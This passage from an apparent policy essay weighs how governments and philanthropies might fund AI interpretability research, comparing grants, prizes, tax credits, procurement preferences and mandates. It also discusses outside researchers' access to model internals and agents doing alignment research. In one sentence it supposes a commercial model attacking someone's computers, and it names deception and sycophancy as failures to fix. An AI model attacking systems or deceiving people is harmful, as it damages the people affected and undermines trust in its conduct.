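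Excluding UKRI's laboratories, the programmes in the table total roughly $95 million over several years. If a third of this went to interpretability, it would be about $32 million, much less than the $150 million Goodfire raised in its last funding round and about a quarter of what 60 researchers would cost a company in a year on the earlier assumptions. The true figure is higher because the total omits AI Forge and ordinary university grants, but outside funders probably spend little compared with the companies.

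Public and philanthropic funders need not match the companies' spending. If general theory makes up only a small part of corporate research, a modest sum could increase it greatly. Watney wanted a much larger effort, on the scale of the Human Genome Project, to map the inner workings of AI systems. The genome project cost about $3 billion, more than 300 times the award to the National Deep Inference Fabric. It also had a clear end point, a complete sequence, while interpretability researchers still disagree about which parts of a network to map.

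The genome project offers a good argument for public funding. The company Celera sequenced many genes before the public project did and restricted their use for up to two years. Heidi Williams found in 2013 that these genes led to about 20% to 30% less subsequent research and product development than genes that were public from the start. So public money can be worthwhile even when a company would do the same research, if the public version lets more people use the results.

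### Whether outsiders need access more than money

A university researcher can have the money for assistants and computers but still be unable to study the internals of Claude or GPT. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that this lack of access is stifling progress in the United States. When they wrote, researchers who wanted to study the internals of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, mostly used R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI had built earlier and better reasoning models but did not let outsiders see their internals.

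Bau and colleagues' first recommendation is sustained funding. They do not say whether access or money limits outsiders more, though people sometimes take them to mean that access does. Their example is also somewhat out of date, since OpenAI released two open reasoning models in August 2025, but the internals of its leading models remain closed to most researchers.

The National Deep Inference Fabric lets outside researchers study a model's internals without receiving a copy of its parameters. Normally a company must either keep the parameters secret, which prevents such study, or publish them, which lets anyone copy the model. With the Fabric, a researcher sends code to the computers that hold the model. The code can read or change the model's internal activity as it runs, and the researcher receives the results. The model's owner can monitor what researchers do and limit how much data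 they download.

So far the Fabric has mainly helped researchers study open models that are too large for their own computers. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. When Meta released the model in 2024, a typical server with eight advanced chips had only 640 gigabytes of memory. Sharing computers solves this problem, but a company would still have little reason to put its best secret model on them, because it would bear any risk of a leak while others gained most of the knowledge.

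Whether a lack of money or a lack of access to models matters more depends on the research. Work on general methods and theory, where spillovers are largest, can often begin with open models, so funding for researchers and computing should help a lot. But a researcher who wants to find out why a particular commercial model attacked someone's computers needs access to that model, and more grants won't help unless the company cooperates. Government could pay for secure access, make it a condition of public contracts, or require it by law. Watney proposed public research into how companies might share models, including who would see which version and who would pay.

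### When AI agents do the research

AI agents are changing what a research budget buys. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

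A hypothetical project might need $2 million for salaries and $500,000 for computing. If AI agents did 80% of the human work and used another $400,000 of computing, the total cost would fall from $2.5 million to $1.3 million, and computing's share of it would rise from 20% to 69%. A funder that still spent most of its money on salaries would be spending too much on staff and too little on computing. UKRI, for example, set aside £2 million at each of its new laboratories for at least ten doctoral students, or up to £200,000 per student.

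AI agents would weaken Goolsbee's objection, because more money could buy more research without bidding up the salaries of a few specialists. It might instead bid up the price of chips, which are also scarce. Agents would also weaken premise 4 if companies no longer had to choose between assigning researchers to capability and assigning them to interpretability, but the two kinds of research would still compete for computing power.

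Anthropic's experiment used small open models, so outsiders with enough computing power could do similar work without special access. For other research, the companies' advantage may grow, since they can use their newest models to do research before anyone else can, and apply them to model internals that outsiders can't see.

Agents also do best when they can measure success. *TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could choose the better of two safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for chance. If this pattern continues, fixing a known fault will become cheap, but people will still have to decide which theory of neural networks deserves ten years of work. Training doctoral students might then remain a good investment, provided they learn both to judge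 research and to carry it out.

### Choosing an instrument

The Federation of American Scientists recommends many ways of paying for interpretability research but does not compare them. These methods address different possible causes of underinvestment, so a government that is unsure which cause applies can easily choose the wrong method.

| Instrument | What the government does | Premises it addresses | Main difficulty |
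|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Pays researchers in advance | 1, 3 and 4 | It must choose the projects, and outsiders may lack access |
| Prizes | Pays for a result that passes a set test | 1 | Someone has to design the test and finance the work |
| Tax credits | Refunds part of a company's research costs | 1 and, in part, 3 | Much of the money goes to research that would happen anyway |
| Advance purchase commitments | Promises to buy a product that does not exist yet | 1 and, in part, 3 | It must be able to describe the product |
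| Procurement preferences | Favours more interpretable systems when it buys AI | 4 | Nobody has an agreed way to rank them |
| Mandates | Makes every company meet a requirement | 2 and 4 | It may require the wrong thing |

Grants suit general theory best, because the researcher does not need to capture any of its value. But how narrowly the funder specifies the work also matters. Howell and colleagues, in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied US Air Force research contracts for small firms. Firms that narrowly won an open competition, where they could propose their own ideas, later raised more venture capital and sold more to the military. Winning a conventional competition, where the Air Force specified what it wanted, had no measurable effect on either. An interpretability funder may likewise do better by describing a broad problem than by asking for a particular tool.

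Tax credits leave the choice of projects to companies, which often know more than officials. In the earlier example, a company would gain $60 million from a $100 million project, so a 40% credit would let it just break even. If the company already did $300 million of interpretability research, the government would also pay $120 million for work the company would have done anyway, bringing the total to $160 million for $100 million of new research. That could still be worthwhile, since the project brings society a net gain of $360 million. A credit that covered only increases in spending would cost less, but companies could relabel other research as interpretability to claim it.

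A funder who offers a prize pays only if someone succeeds. DARPA offered one in 2004 to encourage self-driving cars. No vehicle finished the desert course that year, but a Stanford team won $2 million the next year. The contest was easy to judge because anyone could see whether a car had crossed the finish line. A prize for finding a hidden fault in a model would also be fairly easy to judge, but a prize for understanding a model would be harder.

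Advance purchase commitments have worked for vaccines. Donors promised $1.5 billion to help poor countries buy a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, and manufacturers developed three. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder (2020) report that more than 150 million children received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. A government could similarly promise to buy a monitor that detects deception with a stated accuracy. It could hardly do this for a general theory, because the theory would have no obvious buyer once everyone could read it.

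The government can try to turn the first two-company game into the second by using procurement preferences to reward the company that invests. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that agencies comparing AI systems count poor understanding of how a system works as a cost. If an agency added $2 million to a $10 million bid for an opaque system, the bid would count as $12 million and lose to an $11 million bid for a more interpretable one. The Federation concedes that it is difficult today to rank systems this way.

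Federal contracts may also be too small to change what the companies do. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. A $200 million contract equals about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

A mandate reaches every company at once, so none loses customers to a rival that ignores the problem. It can also apply to harm that falls on outsiders, as liability and compulsory insurance do. The risk is that officials require something costly or useless, and a requirement can do damage even when compliance is free. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, show how with a model of two firms, which might be lenders that use AI to assess applications. A customer's benefit from buying is

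V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

where V is the basic value of the product, q is its quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the loss from a poor explanation. It depends on how badly the firm's style of explanation suits the customer (d), how much that matters (t), and the share of the decision that the firm explains (ξ, from 0 to 1).

When firms explain only part of each decision, and in different ways, each firm attracts the customers its explanations suit. As firms explain more, their explanations differ less and customers care more about price. In the table, the worst-fitting explanation would cost a customer $72, each firm spends $1 million on quality, and the two firms share a million customers equally.

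| Share of each decision that both firms must explain | Price ($) | Profit of each firm ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 35 |
| Half | 36 | 17 |
| 90% | 7.20 | 2.6 |
| All | 0 | −1 |

Customers gain as the requirement rises, since they get better explanations at lower prices. But if the government requires full explanations, both firms lose money and leave the market, and customers can buy from neither. The firms could stay in business with a requirement of up to about 97%.

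The paper's title suggests a stronger case against regulation than its results support. Mohammadi and colleagues find that mandates generally leave society at least as well off as voluntary schemes, and that unregulated firms may explain less than they could, even though explaining more costs nothing. In the paper's example, the best mandate is very demanding, but it would add little because unregulated firms would already explain about 94% of each decision.

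The model is a better guide to consumer lending than to frontier AI. It includes only firms and their customers, so it omits harm to outsiders, which is much of the case for mandates. It also assumes that methods of explanation already exist, so it doesn't address whether a mandate would lead anyone to fund research into better ones.
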